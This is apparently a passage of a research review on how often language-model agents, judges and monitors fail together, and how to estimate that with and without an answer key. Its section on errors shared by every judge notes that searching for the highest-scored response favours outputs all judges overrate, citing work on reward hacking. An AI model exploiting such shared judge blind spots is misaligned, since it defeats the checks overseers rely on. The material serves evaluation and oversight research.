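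The models were small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran with extended reasoning turned off. Even the best model got the order of magnitude right on only about a third of the questions. Stronger models that can look up facts might share less error.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper from the research site Future Shock, reports a drop like the one on the leaderboards. It analyzes past results from 395 models on 27,842 items. The median CAPA score was 0.498, while the median residual correlation, after adjustment for difficulty and discrimination, was −0.018. These are different measures, so the drop is not due purely to difficulty. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models had enough results in common to compare, and the public data are not detailed enough to repeat the whole analysis.

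Zinner also gave 1,500 new items to ten models accessed through fixed services. A small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between models from different families. The models that failed together were not grouped by developer, unlike the Hugging Face clusters that Jo and colleagues found. The comparison with past results covered only six developer families, so it is weak evidence that a model's origin doesn't matter.

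### Hard for people and hard for models

These results seem to contradict Kohli's finding that item difficulty explained little of the gap between real and independent judges. But Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' mistakes. Several studies suggest that the two measures have little in common.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted a Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They compared the fitted question difficulties with measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on a mathematics benchmark, but on MMLU-Pro its correlation was −0.28. Some of these measures are poor indicators of what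 people find hard. For example, a long answer can be easy to write.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight people and 17 open-weight models rated the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers estimated each summary's quality and each rater's strictness separately for people and models, then measured how far the actual ratings were from the ratings those estimates predicted. They treated a summary as hard to judge on a criterion when the differences were large.

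The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their deviations had a correlation of only 0.15. When the comparison included only three human experts and the seven larger models, the correlation was 0.69 for quality (measured by ranks) and 0.09 for deviations. Deviations averaged over so few people are noisy, which would weaken any correlation. But the groups also differed systematically in what they found hard. Models had more trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, and people had more trouble judging coherence.

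Human and model difficulty match more closely in puzzles and mathematics. In *RIDE* (2025), human difficulty ratings for competition problems had a correlation of −0.52 with the models' average accuracy, so models tended to do worse on problems that people rated harder. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. By contrast, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies in which models graded short answers, found that agreement between human graders did not reliably predict how well models graded the same items.

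Kohli's labeling tasks are more like judging and grading than competition mathematics, so human disagreement plausibly missed most of what made those items hard for models.

Suppose every current model misreads double negatives, which most people handle easily. An adjustment based on human difficulty leaves those failures in the residuals, where they appear as a weakness that the models share. An adjustment based on the models' own errors classifies the same items as hard and removes the failures from the residuals. The first adjustment therefore measures whether models fail together more than human difficulty would predict, while the second measures whether two particular models fail together more than models in general do.

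Kordi and colleagues checked their fitted difficulties on models from the Qwen3 family, which had played no part in the original fit. These models also did worse on the items with higher fitted difficulty, so the difficulties carry over to new models. A weakness that all models have would carry over too, so the check does not settle which description is right.

### Which number to use

Someone relying on a second agent as a backup needs the unadjusted joint-failure rate. In the example with obvious and subtle faults, the second agent misses 83% of the faults the first misses. The residual correlation between the agents is zero, and a reader who saw only that figure might expect the second agent to miss 10% of those faults.

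The adjusted figure helps decide what to change. If two agents have a high residual correlation compared with a broad range of models, they probably share something that other models don't, and replacing one of them may help. If φ is high but the residual correlation is near zero, another model from the same range will probably miss the same faults.

In that case, identifying the hard items in advance may help more. If an operator could recognize the 100 documents with subtle faults and send them to a person, both agents would miss the same fault in the remaining 900 only about once in eleven batches. The person would have to be better than the agents at finding subtle faults, which is a reason to test people on those documents too.

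## What disagreement reveals without an answer key

An operator who runs two agents on fresh tasks can count how often their answers differ without grading anything. On yes-or-no questions, two agents disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. Adding their error rates counts every joint failure twice, and joint failures produce no disagreement, so

disagreement rate = p₁ + p₂ − 2·P(both wrong)

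The first pair of document reviewers each had an error rate of 10%, and both missed the fault in 4.6% of documents. By the formula, exactly one of them missed it in 20% − 9.2% = 10.8% of documents.

The trouble is that the operator knows only the left side. Here are four pairs of agents that all disagree on 10% of items:

| Error rate of each agent | Both wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | −0.05 |
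| 5.3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.76 |

Each agent catches all of the other's errors in the first row but misses five out of six in the last. The disagreement rate is the same in both rows, so it does not determine the correlation.

If two agents disagree on 10% of items, their error rates add up to at least 10%, because every disagreement contains at least one wrong answer. The worse agent must therefore be wrong on at least 5% of items. This also holds for questions with more than two possible answers. The disagreement rate doesn't set a similar upper limit, because both agents could be wrong on every item where they agree.

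*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on the fact that disagreement rules out some combinations of accuracies, while complete agreement rules out none. This logic can be used as an alarm for agents that fall below a required accuracy. If an operator requires two document reviewers to each be right at least 95% of the time, their error rates can add up to at most 10%. If they disagree on 12% of documents, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one reviewer falls short. The alarm gives no false positives, but it doesn't show which agent is at fault, and it misses mistakes that both agents share.

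The worked example in Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) overstates what graders' verdicts can prove without an answer key. GPT-4 and a benchmark's creators judged the same 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the first reply, the second or a tie. The paper concludes from their verdicts that the two graders cannot both be more than 50% accurate in all three categories. But an answer key with 5 wins for the first reply, 15 for the second and 5 ties is consistent with the published counts, and it would make both graders at least 60% accurate in every category. One grader did get only one of seven ties right, but the verdicts alone don't prove that.

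Agreement with a second agent can be used to estimate the first agent's accuracy under certain conditions, which *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives from the same identity. For yes-or-no answers, agreement equals the first agent's accuracy if exactly half of the second agent's errors are shared. The document reviewers share 46% of their errors, so their agreement of 89.2% is close to their accuracy of 90%. If they shared more than half of their errors, agreement would overstate accuracy, and the operator could not tell without an answer key.

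### Estimating error rates by assuming independence

Statisticians have estimated error rates without an answer key for decades by adding an assumption about how errors coincide. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true value may be unavailable. It works as follows:

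1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and calculate how often each observer gives each answer when the key says "yes" and when it says "no".
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, giving more weight to reliable observers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The third step multiplies the observers' probabilities together. This is valid only under conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one observer's error does not make another's more likely.

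Hard items are enough to break this assumption. In the previous section's example, agents miss 1% of the 900 documents with obvious faults and 91% of the 100 with subtle ones. The operator sees several agents' verdicts of "fault" or "no fault" but does not know that every document is faulty. The Dawid-Skene method can fit these verdicts perfectly by treating the 100 subtle cases as clean documents that the agents were usually right to pass. It would then estimate each agent's error rate at 1.8% instead of 10%, and predict about one joint failure instead of 83. Because the fit is perfect, no statistical check of the verdicts would reveal the mistake, however many agents took part.

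Gorbett and colleagues found similar failures with real models. They used the method to estimate both error rates in each pair of models and took the lower rate as the upper limit on false agreement, since two models cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. When they read the verdicts from the models' outputs, measured false agreement exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 comparisons. On the IMDB film reviews, it exceeded the limit for 51 of 78 pairs.

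#### Three agents, three equations

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the disagreement identity itself, written in terms of agreement. If the errors of two agents are independent, P(both wrong) is p₁p₂, and the identity becomes

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)

where d₁₂ is the disagreement rate of agents 1 and 2. Three agents give three such equations for three unknown error rates, and the solution for the first agent is

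(1 − 2p₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

If every pair disagrees on 18% of items, the right side is 0.64, so 1 − 2p₁ is 0.8 and the error rate is 10%. The solution also assumes the agents do better than chance, because reversing every answer would leave the disagreements unchanged.

If three agents read the documents with obvious and subtle faults, each pair would disagree on 3.4% of documents. The formula would give an error rate of 1.7%, again far below the true 10%.

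Platanios and his co-authors knew that real classifiers seldom err independently, so they also proposed a method for dependent errors. Three agents have seven unknown error rates: one for each agent, one for each pair erring together and one for all three erring together. The observed agreement rates give only four equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method selects the solution in which errors are as close to independent as possible. For the document reviewers, a fully independent solution fits the disagreements, so the method would select it and return 1.7% again.

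In tests on two real data sets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. One data set came from a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as city or fruit. Some of its classifiers used spelling and others used the surrounding words, so they had different reasons to fail. The method is less promising for language-model agents that have similar training and read the same document.

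The independence formula sometimes gives impossible results, which show that the errors are not independent. For example, if agent 1 disagrees with each of two other agents on 10% of items, and those two disagree with each other on 20%, the formula gives agent 1 an error rate of −1.6%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, considers this formula mistaken and derives another, with separate accuracies for each true answer. The paper uses impossible results from the new formula to discard groups of classifiers that are too correlated. Estimates from the remaining groups were sometimes accurate to about 1%, but even small correlations could cause problems. The documents with subtle faults would produce no impossible results, because the agents' verdicts on them look exactly like those of independent agents.

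### Predicting accuracy from agreement on familiar data

Operators often have graded benchmarks even when their new tasks are ungraded. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to use these benchmarks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They tested hundreds of neural networks, mostly image classifiers, on familiar data and on data that differed from it, such as photographs with artificial fog.

On many such data sets, the models' accuracies on new data lie close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on familiar data. The agreement rates of pairs of models also lie close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Finding the agreement line requires no answer key for the new data, so the method is:

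1. Measure each model's accuracy on the familiar data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on both sets of data and fit the line.
3. Apply that line to each model's familiar accuracy to predict its accuracy on the new data.

The researchers fit the line after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage to a position on the bell curve. For example, if the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.3, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data should have about 85% accuracy on the new data. A more elaborate version also uses each pair's agreement on the new data directly and needs at least three models.

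On eight data sets where the lines held, this version's predictions were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two where they did not hold, images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, the average error was about 5 points. An operator can check whether the agreement rates lie on a line, which is an advantage over methods that give no sign of when they fail. But Baek and colleagues only observed that the two lines match, which does not guarantee a match elsewhere. They do not claim the match is universal, and it did not appear in other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

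The regularity holds only if models disagree more as they become less accurate. If a new kind of document makes every model fail in the same way, accuracy drops while agreement stays high, and the method predicts little change in accuracy.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found this problem in classifiers trained briefly from the same base model. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training examples, they agreed too much on new data. On distorted images, the predicted accuracies were off by an average of 36% to 37% of the true value. Starting each copy with a different random final layer reduced the error to 15%. On language tasks, classifiers built from different base models also followed the pattern, but the base models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, were far weaker than today's. Agents that use the same model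 with different instructions may well resemble the copies that agreed too much.

Even good accuracy estimates can leave the joint-failure rate uncertain. Rearranging the identity for yes-or-no answers gives P(both wrong) = (p₁ + p₂ − disagreement rate) / 2. The first document reviewers each have an error rate of 10%, and their joint-failure rate is 4.6%. If a method estimated both error rates at 8%, the formula would give a joint-failure rate of 2.6%, little more than half the true value.

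### Errors that every judge shares

Many agents give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but scores have the same limitation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a panel's scores cannot reveal an error common to all its judges. They model each judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a constant offset for that judge and prompt, and an error that varies from response to response.

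Judges' scores alone can't separate a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. Adding any amount to the response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score the same. If three judges give an essay 8, 8 and 7, their disagreement is the same whether the essay deserves about 8 or deserves 5 and all three overrate it by about three points.

Suppose the error of each of four judges has a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and these parts are independent. Then

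variance of the average score's error = variance of shared part + (variance of own part) / 4

expected disagreement = ¾ × variance of own part

Suppose there are four judges, and each judge's own part of the error has a variance of 1. Their expected disagreement is then 0.75, however large the shared part of the error is. The error variance of their average score is 0.25 if there is no shared part, but rises fivefold to 1.25 if the shared part also has a variance of 1.

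This matters especially when someone generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. The search favors responses that all the judges overrate, and a larger search is more likely to find one.

*Wrong Together* (2026) studies models that simulate how people in different countries would answer questions. An estimated 58% of the variance in the simulators' errors was common to all of them (interval 53% to 65%). The researchers used countries with known answers to estimate a correction for each question. Applying these corrections to the simulators' predictions for other countries reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. The simulators' disagreement did not change, because every simulator received the same correction.

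The missing information has to come from outside the panel, from what Afrin and Shihab call a quality anchor. One anchor may not be enough, because its random errors look exactly like an error that all the judges share. If a human score is one point too low, for instance, every judge appears one point too generous. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors with independent errors remove this effect. They recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a judge from outside the panel.

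Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* that two models may give the same answer because both reasoned well independently or because they learned the same habits from shared training data. The paper's test for dependence therefore uses tasks with verifiable answers.

### Asking for contradictory claims

Some errors are visible without an answer key because an agent contradicts itself. If a classifier puts one item in two mutually exclusive categories, at least one of its answers is wrong. A second paper by Platanios, Poon and colleagues, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), uses such contradictions to estimate classifiers' accuracy.

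Gorbett and colleagues extended this idea to errors that two models share. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets: Geometry of Truth, TruthfulQA, BoolQ, IMDB and RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another. For every dataset except TruthfulQA, they could pair each claim with an opposite without knowing which was true. For example, they paired the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger.

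Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a false claim. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor, a lower bound on false agreement that requires no answer key and no assumption of independence.

The floor doesn't count shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. If the other 4 are shared flips, they look the same as pairs that both models judged correctly. The floor also doesn't count pairs where one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one.

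How much the floor catches depends heavily on how the researchers read the models' verdicts. At first it seemed to catch 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' outputs, but those outputs had a strong bias toward "yes", which produces contradictions. The researchers then adjusted the outputs so that they accepted claims as often as the probes of the models' activations did:

| Dataset | Outputs: caught by the floor | Outputs: shared flips | Probes: caught by the floor | Probes: shared flips |
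|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | 78% | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| BoolQ | 33% | 29% | 5% | 73% |
| RTE | 30% | 27% | 21% | 47% |
| IMDB | 45% | 17% | 34% | 26% |

The percentages are shares of all false agreement, and the probes are the same type that gave the 9.1% false-agreement rate reported earlier. They were trained on both claims of each pair, which pushed them toward consistent answers. On BoolQ, the floor accounted for only 5% of their false agreement. Training a model to avoid contradictions can therefore lower the floor even if the model accepts just as many falsehoods.

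An operator may find it more useful to measure false agreement as a share of the pairs on which both models accept at least one claim in common. With the adjusted outputs, 8% to 37% of these agreements were false for the typical pair of models on BoolQ, RTE and IMDB. From the floor alone, an operator could conclude only that at least 2% to 11% were false. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound is possible without labels or further assumptions. The only guaranteed upper bound on false agreement is the rate at which both models accept a common claim. For outputs at their original threshold, that rate was typically between 71% and 94%, too high to be much use.

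The floor also requires that the two claims in each pair cannot both be true. If an operator generates opposites automatically, some pairs may contain two true claims. Accepting both is then correct, and the guarantee fails.

### Finding the false agreements

A lower bound doesn't show which of the claims the models agree on are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector, using the activations of both models in a pair, to rank the claims that both models' probes accepted, with the most suspicious first.

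They measured the ranking by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false agreement a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

When the researchers trained and tested the detector on different claims from the same dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.82 with the first type of probe and 0.73 with the second. The averages fell to 0.64 and 0.66 when they trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth. On Geometry of Truth, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of agreed claims found 78% of the false agreements when the detector had trained on that dataset, but only 38% when it had not. On TruthfulQA, 40% of the claims flagged by the detector trained on the other datasets were false, barely more than the 36% expected from random review.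 For some pairs of models, the detector's ranking was worse than chance.

The detector did not appear to use any signal specific to shared errors. A version that used only one model's activations did as well as the version that used both models'. An ordinary probe for truth did better than either, with an AUROC of 0.90, but it also needed labels from the dataset under test.

A simpler score ranked claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. It reached 0.71 with the first type of probe and 0.77 with the second, better than the detector trained on other datasets. The score needs no labels for false agreements, but the probes need labeled claims for training. All these methods need access to the models' activations, which companies usually don't give to customers who use their models over the internet.

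### Grading a sample of the agreed items

The easiest fix is to grade a random sample of the items on which the agents agree. On yes-or-no questions, these items include every joint failure. The sample therefore gives a direct estimate of the joint failure rate, the missing term in the disagreement identity, without assuming that the agents' errors are independent.

Suppose two agents answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 1,000. The operator picks 300 of the 9,000 questions they agreed on at random, has a person grade them, and finds that both agents are wrong on 6. That is 2.0% of the sample, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.74% to 4.30%. The agents agreed on 90% of all questions, so the estimated joint-failure rate is 0.9 × 2.0% = 1.8% of all questions, with an interval from 0.67% to 3.87%.

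This already rules out the worst row of the table at the start of the section. If each agent had an error rate of 30% and both were wrong on 25% of items, about 28% of the agreed answers would be wrong, or about 83 in a sample of 300.

To estimate the error rates and φ, the operator must also grade disagreements. Suppose a random sample of 200 shows that agent 1 was wrong on 120 and agent 2 on 80. Disagreements make up 10% of all items, so agent 1 alone is wrong on about 6% and agent 2 alone on about 4%. The two samples together fill in the whole table:

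| | Agent 2 wrong | Agent 2 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 wrong** | 1.8% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| **Agent 1 right** | 4.0% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| **Total** | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |

If these two agents erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.45% of items. They fail together four times as often, which gives a φ of about 0.21. Across the interval for joint failures, φ ranges from about 0.07 to 0.39, and that range does not yet include uncertainty in the graded disagreements.

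When a question has more than two possible answers, both agents can be wrong and still disagree. The operator finds these cases by grading the disagreements and adds them to the joint failures among the items where the agents agreed.

An operator who graded only disagreements would see no joint failures on yes-or-no questions and would underestimate both agents' error rates. Disagreements are a quicker way to find errors, because each one is certain to contain an error, while in the agreed sample the person had to grade 50 items for every error found.

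The sample must also be random. If the operator grades only the agreed items that a detector rates most suspicious, their error rate will probably be higher than the rate among all agreed items. A detector can still help if every agreed item has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the operator weights the results accordingly. An item with a 10% chance of selection, for example, counts as ten items.

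The grader's mistakes, like mistakes in an answer key, matter most when errors are rare. A person who wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as errors would add about three false errors to a sample of 300, half as many as the six in the example. A person who misses the same subtle faults as the agents would count joint failures as successes. A third language model is a cheaper grader, but if it makes the same mistakes as the agents, it will miss the errors that the sample is meant to find.

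## Whether a measured correlation carries over to new tasks

A graded sample shows how often two agents failed together on past tasks. Someone planning a new system usually has only benchmark results and needs to predict how often the agents will fail together on other tasks. A correlation measured on a benchmark helps only if it makes that prediction more accurate than one based on the agents' error rates alone.

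Anyone with two graded sets of tasks can test this. Measure φ for each pair of agents on one set, use it to predict joint failures on the other set, and compare the result with a prediction from error rates alone. Suppose a pair has a φ of 0.5 on biology questions, where the average for all pairs is 0.4. On law questions, the two agents have error rates of 20% and 30%. There are three ways to predict their joint failures on law:

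| What the prediction uses | Predicted joint-failure rate |
|---|---|
| Error rates on law, assuming independence | 6.0% |
| Error rates on law and the average φ of all pairs | 13.3% |
| Error rates on law and the pair's own φ | 15.2% |

If the agents fail together on 16% of law questions, the last prediction is the most accurate for this pair. A fair test would repeat the comparison for many pairs. If the average φ predicts as well as each pair's own φ, the benchmark shows that models in general share errors but gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

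### Predicting shared errors from how models write

Tieman and Markou found that models that write alike share more wrong answers, so writing style could predict shared errors without graded answers. To measure style, they had each of their 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. They counted shared wrong answers on benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

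Their measure starts from normalized compression distance. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined end to end, then

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers each compress to 400 bytes. If one is nearly a copy of the other, the joined text might compress to 420 bytes, so the distance is (420 − 400)/400 = 0.05. If the answers share no patterns, the joined text compresses to about 800 bytes and the distance is about 1. The average distances for the 703 pairs of models ranged from 0.48 to 0.86.

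Length and the mix of characters also affect this distance. To remove their effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times and calculated the distances between the shuffled texts. Shuffling changes the order of the characters but preserves the length and the mix. For each prompt, they fitted a line that predicts the real distance from the shuffled one, then subtracted the prediction from the real distance. The score for a pair of models is the average of these differences over all prompts. A positive score means the two models write more differently than length and character mix would predict.

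The shuffling reversed the conclusion. With accuracy held constant, pairs with a larger raw distance shared slightly more wrong answers (average rank correlation 0.10), while pairs with a higher score shared fewer (−0.15).

The main analysis also controls for how much the models' open-ended answers differed in meaning. With this control, the partial correlation between the score and shared wrong answers, corrected for chance and popular wrong options, was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four. The score also predicted joint failure, whether or not the wrong answers matched (partial correlation −0.200).

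The size of the association depends on the compression program and the method of comparing meaning. Two stronger methods of comparing meaning reduced it to −0.128 and −0.106. With gzip as the compression program, it was −0.070 under the original method and slightly positive under the two stronger ones. The results varied much less when the analysis removed each model's general tendencies and left only what is specific to the pair, with values between −0.21 and −0.28 for every combination of four compressors and three methods of comparing meaning.

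#### Choosing a pair and choosing a panel

With a correlation of −0.216, the score is a poor predictor of how many wrong answers any one pair will share. The squared correlation is 0.047, so the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the controls. If you compare two pairs that are alike in accuracy and meaning, and the data roughly follow a bell curve, the pair with the higher score will share fewer wrong answers about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

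A weak signal can be more useful when there are many panels to choose from. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models and selected the 200 whose members wrote most differently from one another. A panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it. Per 100 questions, the selected panels gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for random panels of similar accuracy.

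Using the five models as successive backups would help less. On the nine benchmarks with enough data, the selected panels had 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five members got wrong. The advantage in voting also depended on how many models had to agree. When four of the five had to agree, the selected panels answered fewer questions and were about as accurate on those they answered.

In this study, the writing samples are separate from the benchmark questions and the comparison panels have similar accuracy, both of which a good test requires. But every benchmark question had a fixed answer that a program could check. The researchers left agent tasks, which involve tools and messages between agents, to future work. They hypothesize that the association will carry over to systems of several agents.

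### Does it help to choose different makers?

Choosing models from different companies is much simpler than compressing their answers. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether product descriptions supported stated facts, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Each model used three prompts, which made 21 judges, and every judge checked 12,726 products. The average φ was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

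However, "family" here means one model with three prompts. The 0.53 therefore shows that changing the prompt does little to make a model's errors independent. It doesn't measure the error correlation between two different models from one company.

With an average φ of 0.36 over all pairs, the 21 judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Seven judges with the cross-family φ of 0.34 would be equivalent to about 2.3, so the other 14 add very little. Scarinci and colleagues found that panels of three averaged 91.8% accuracy with three models and one prompt, and 89.9% with one model and three prompts.

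These figures come from one task, and the answer key depended partly on the judges. The researchers accepted 88.9% of the labels without human review because most judges agreed with the label from the program that generated the data. If most judges made the same mistake as that program, the answer key counted their answer as correct, so the true correlation may be higher. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels rejected 12.

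Results from other studies are mixed. On résumé scores, Kim and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of a shared company from zero. Company, accuracy and the other features in their regressions explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in shared errors on their three datasets. On Fermi problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found no detectable increase in correlation between models from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower φ between models from different families, but false agreement barely changed. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs.

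Whether one model derives from another is probably more informative than who made them. In the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. One was a vision model built on a language model related to the other. Outsiders often don't know about such connections, especially when the models come from different companies.

A company's software can also make its models fail together. A Stanford AIMS Lab page lists a question about Judaism and sexuality that 93% of the models answered correctly. It shows no answer from two Gemini models and marks both wrong. A content filter could explain the missing answers. If so, the two models would tend to fail together on sensitive subjects, but an operator could infer little from that about how they would handle invoices.

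### Predicting which models a judge will overrate

Kuai and colleagues tested more directly whether dependence carries over. They measured dependence among 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, then used those measurements to predict judges' mistakes on 1,000 law and business questions and on the mathematics problems in MATH-500.

One of their measures, the behavioral entanglement index, counts unexpected joint failures and gives the most weight to easy questions. For each pair of models and each question, the calculation is:

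1. Use the share of the other 16 models that failed the question as its difficulty.
2. Estimate each model's probability of failing a question that difficult, and multiply the two probabilities.
3. Subtract the product from 1 if both models failed, or from 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply the result by the share of the other models that succeeded.

The index is the average of all the questions' contributions. Suppose both models fail a question that 90% of the others get right, and each had a 10% chance of failing. The question contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89. If both fail a question that only 10% of the others get right, and each had a 90% chance of failing, it contributes 0.1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.02. A second measure is based on whether two models choose the same wrong option, with more weight on matches that are unlikely given the other models' choices.

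Three of the models then judged other models' answers. For each pair of judge and judged model, the researchers calculated the share of approved answers that were correct, and how far this fell below the judge's overall rate. The entanglement index had a rank correlation with this shortfall of 0.51 on law and business and 0.44 on MATH-500. For the measure of matching wrong options, the rank correlations were 0.52 and 0.46. For the ordinary Pearson correlation between models, they were 0.06 and 0.19, neither distinguishable from zero.

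This is some of the best evidence that dependence can carry over to other subjects and answer formats, but accuracy may explain part of it. A judge's approvals will usually be less reliable for a weak model because more of that model's answers are wrong. The entanglement index can also be higher for weak models because, unlike φ, it is not rescaled for error rates. The main comparison includes five other measures of dependence but not the accuracy of the model being judged. The reported weighting for easy questions was also the best of six on both test sets, and without any weighting, the rank correlation on MATH-500 was 0.03.

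Kuai and colleagues' method did barely better than weighting judges by accuracy alone. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also accounting for dependence between the judges raised it to 88.2%.

### From one benchmark to another

There appears to be no published study of whether the pairs with the highest φ on one benchmark also have the highest φ on another. Public data would allow one. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes whether each of 71 models answered each of 13,868 exam questions correctly, with no gaps. The steps would be:

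1. Choose two subjects, such as law and biology, with equally large sets of questions.
2. Calculate φ for all 2,485 pairs of models in each subject, and correlate the two lists.
3. Estimate how much of each list is noise by comparing φ on random sets of questions from the same subject.
4. Predict joint failures in one subject from φ in the other, and compare the result with the two simpler predictions in the table at the start of this section.

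The third step matters because noise lowers the measured correlation between subjects. If two equally large sets from the same subject give lists with a correlation of 0.8, and sets from different subjects give 0.6, the correlation between subjects without noise would be about 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

A high correlation between the two subjects' lists of φ values could still come mostly from individual models. Tieman and Markou find that individual models account for 61% to 85% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared wrong answers, depending on the benchmark. A model that shares errors with almost every other model will raise φ for all of its pairs in both subjects. To find out whether the error correlation of particular pairs carries over, researchers would need to remove each model's average effect before correlating the lists. They should also leave out pairs of near-copies, which would make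 very similar errors in any subject.

Even a good result would apply only to multiple-choice exams and models from 2024 or earlier. Changing the answer format alone can make a prediction wrong, as Chen's test without answer options showed.

### After a model update

No study appears to have tested whether φ also stays the same after a model update. Kuai and colleagues warn that dependence between models is not permanent, and recommend repeating audits as versions change. The Stanford data would allow a first test because they include dated versions of several models, such as GPT-4o from May and August 2024. Researchers could calculate φ between each version and the other 69 models, then compare the two lists.

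They would also need to remeasure the error rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rate fell from 17.3% to 13.6% between two versions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from about 22% to 26%. Suppose Gemini 1.5 Pro had a φ of 0.5 with the August version of GPT-4o, which has an error rate of 15%, and the update left φ unchanged. The pair's joint-failure rate would still fall from 9.4% to 8.2%.

An update to an agent may also change its instructions or tools. The Stanford data cannot show the effect of those changes, because every model only answered exam questions.

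### Questions that the models have already seen

Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model may then answer from memory, which makes its error rate on the benchmark lower than on new tasks. The effect on φ depends on which models have seen which questions. Suppose two agents would perform on new questions like the first pair of document reviewers, and each always answers correctly when it has seen the question:

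| Questions seen in training | Error rates | Both wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% and 10% | 4.6% | 0.40 |
| Both have seen the same half | 5% and 5% | 2.3% | 0.43 |
| Only one has seen half | 5% and 10% | 2.3% | 0.28 |
| Each has seen a different half | 5% and 5% | 0% | −0.05 |

If both agents have already seen the same benchmark questions, φ hardly changes, but they fail together only half as often on the benchmark as they can be expected to on new tasks. If they have seen different questions, the benchmark makes the agents look independent when they are not.

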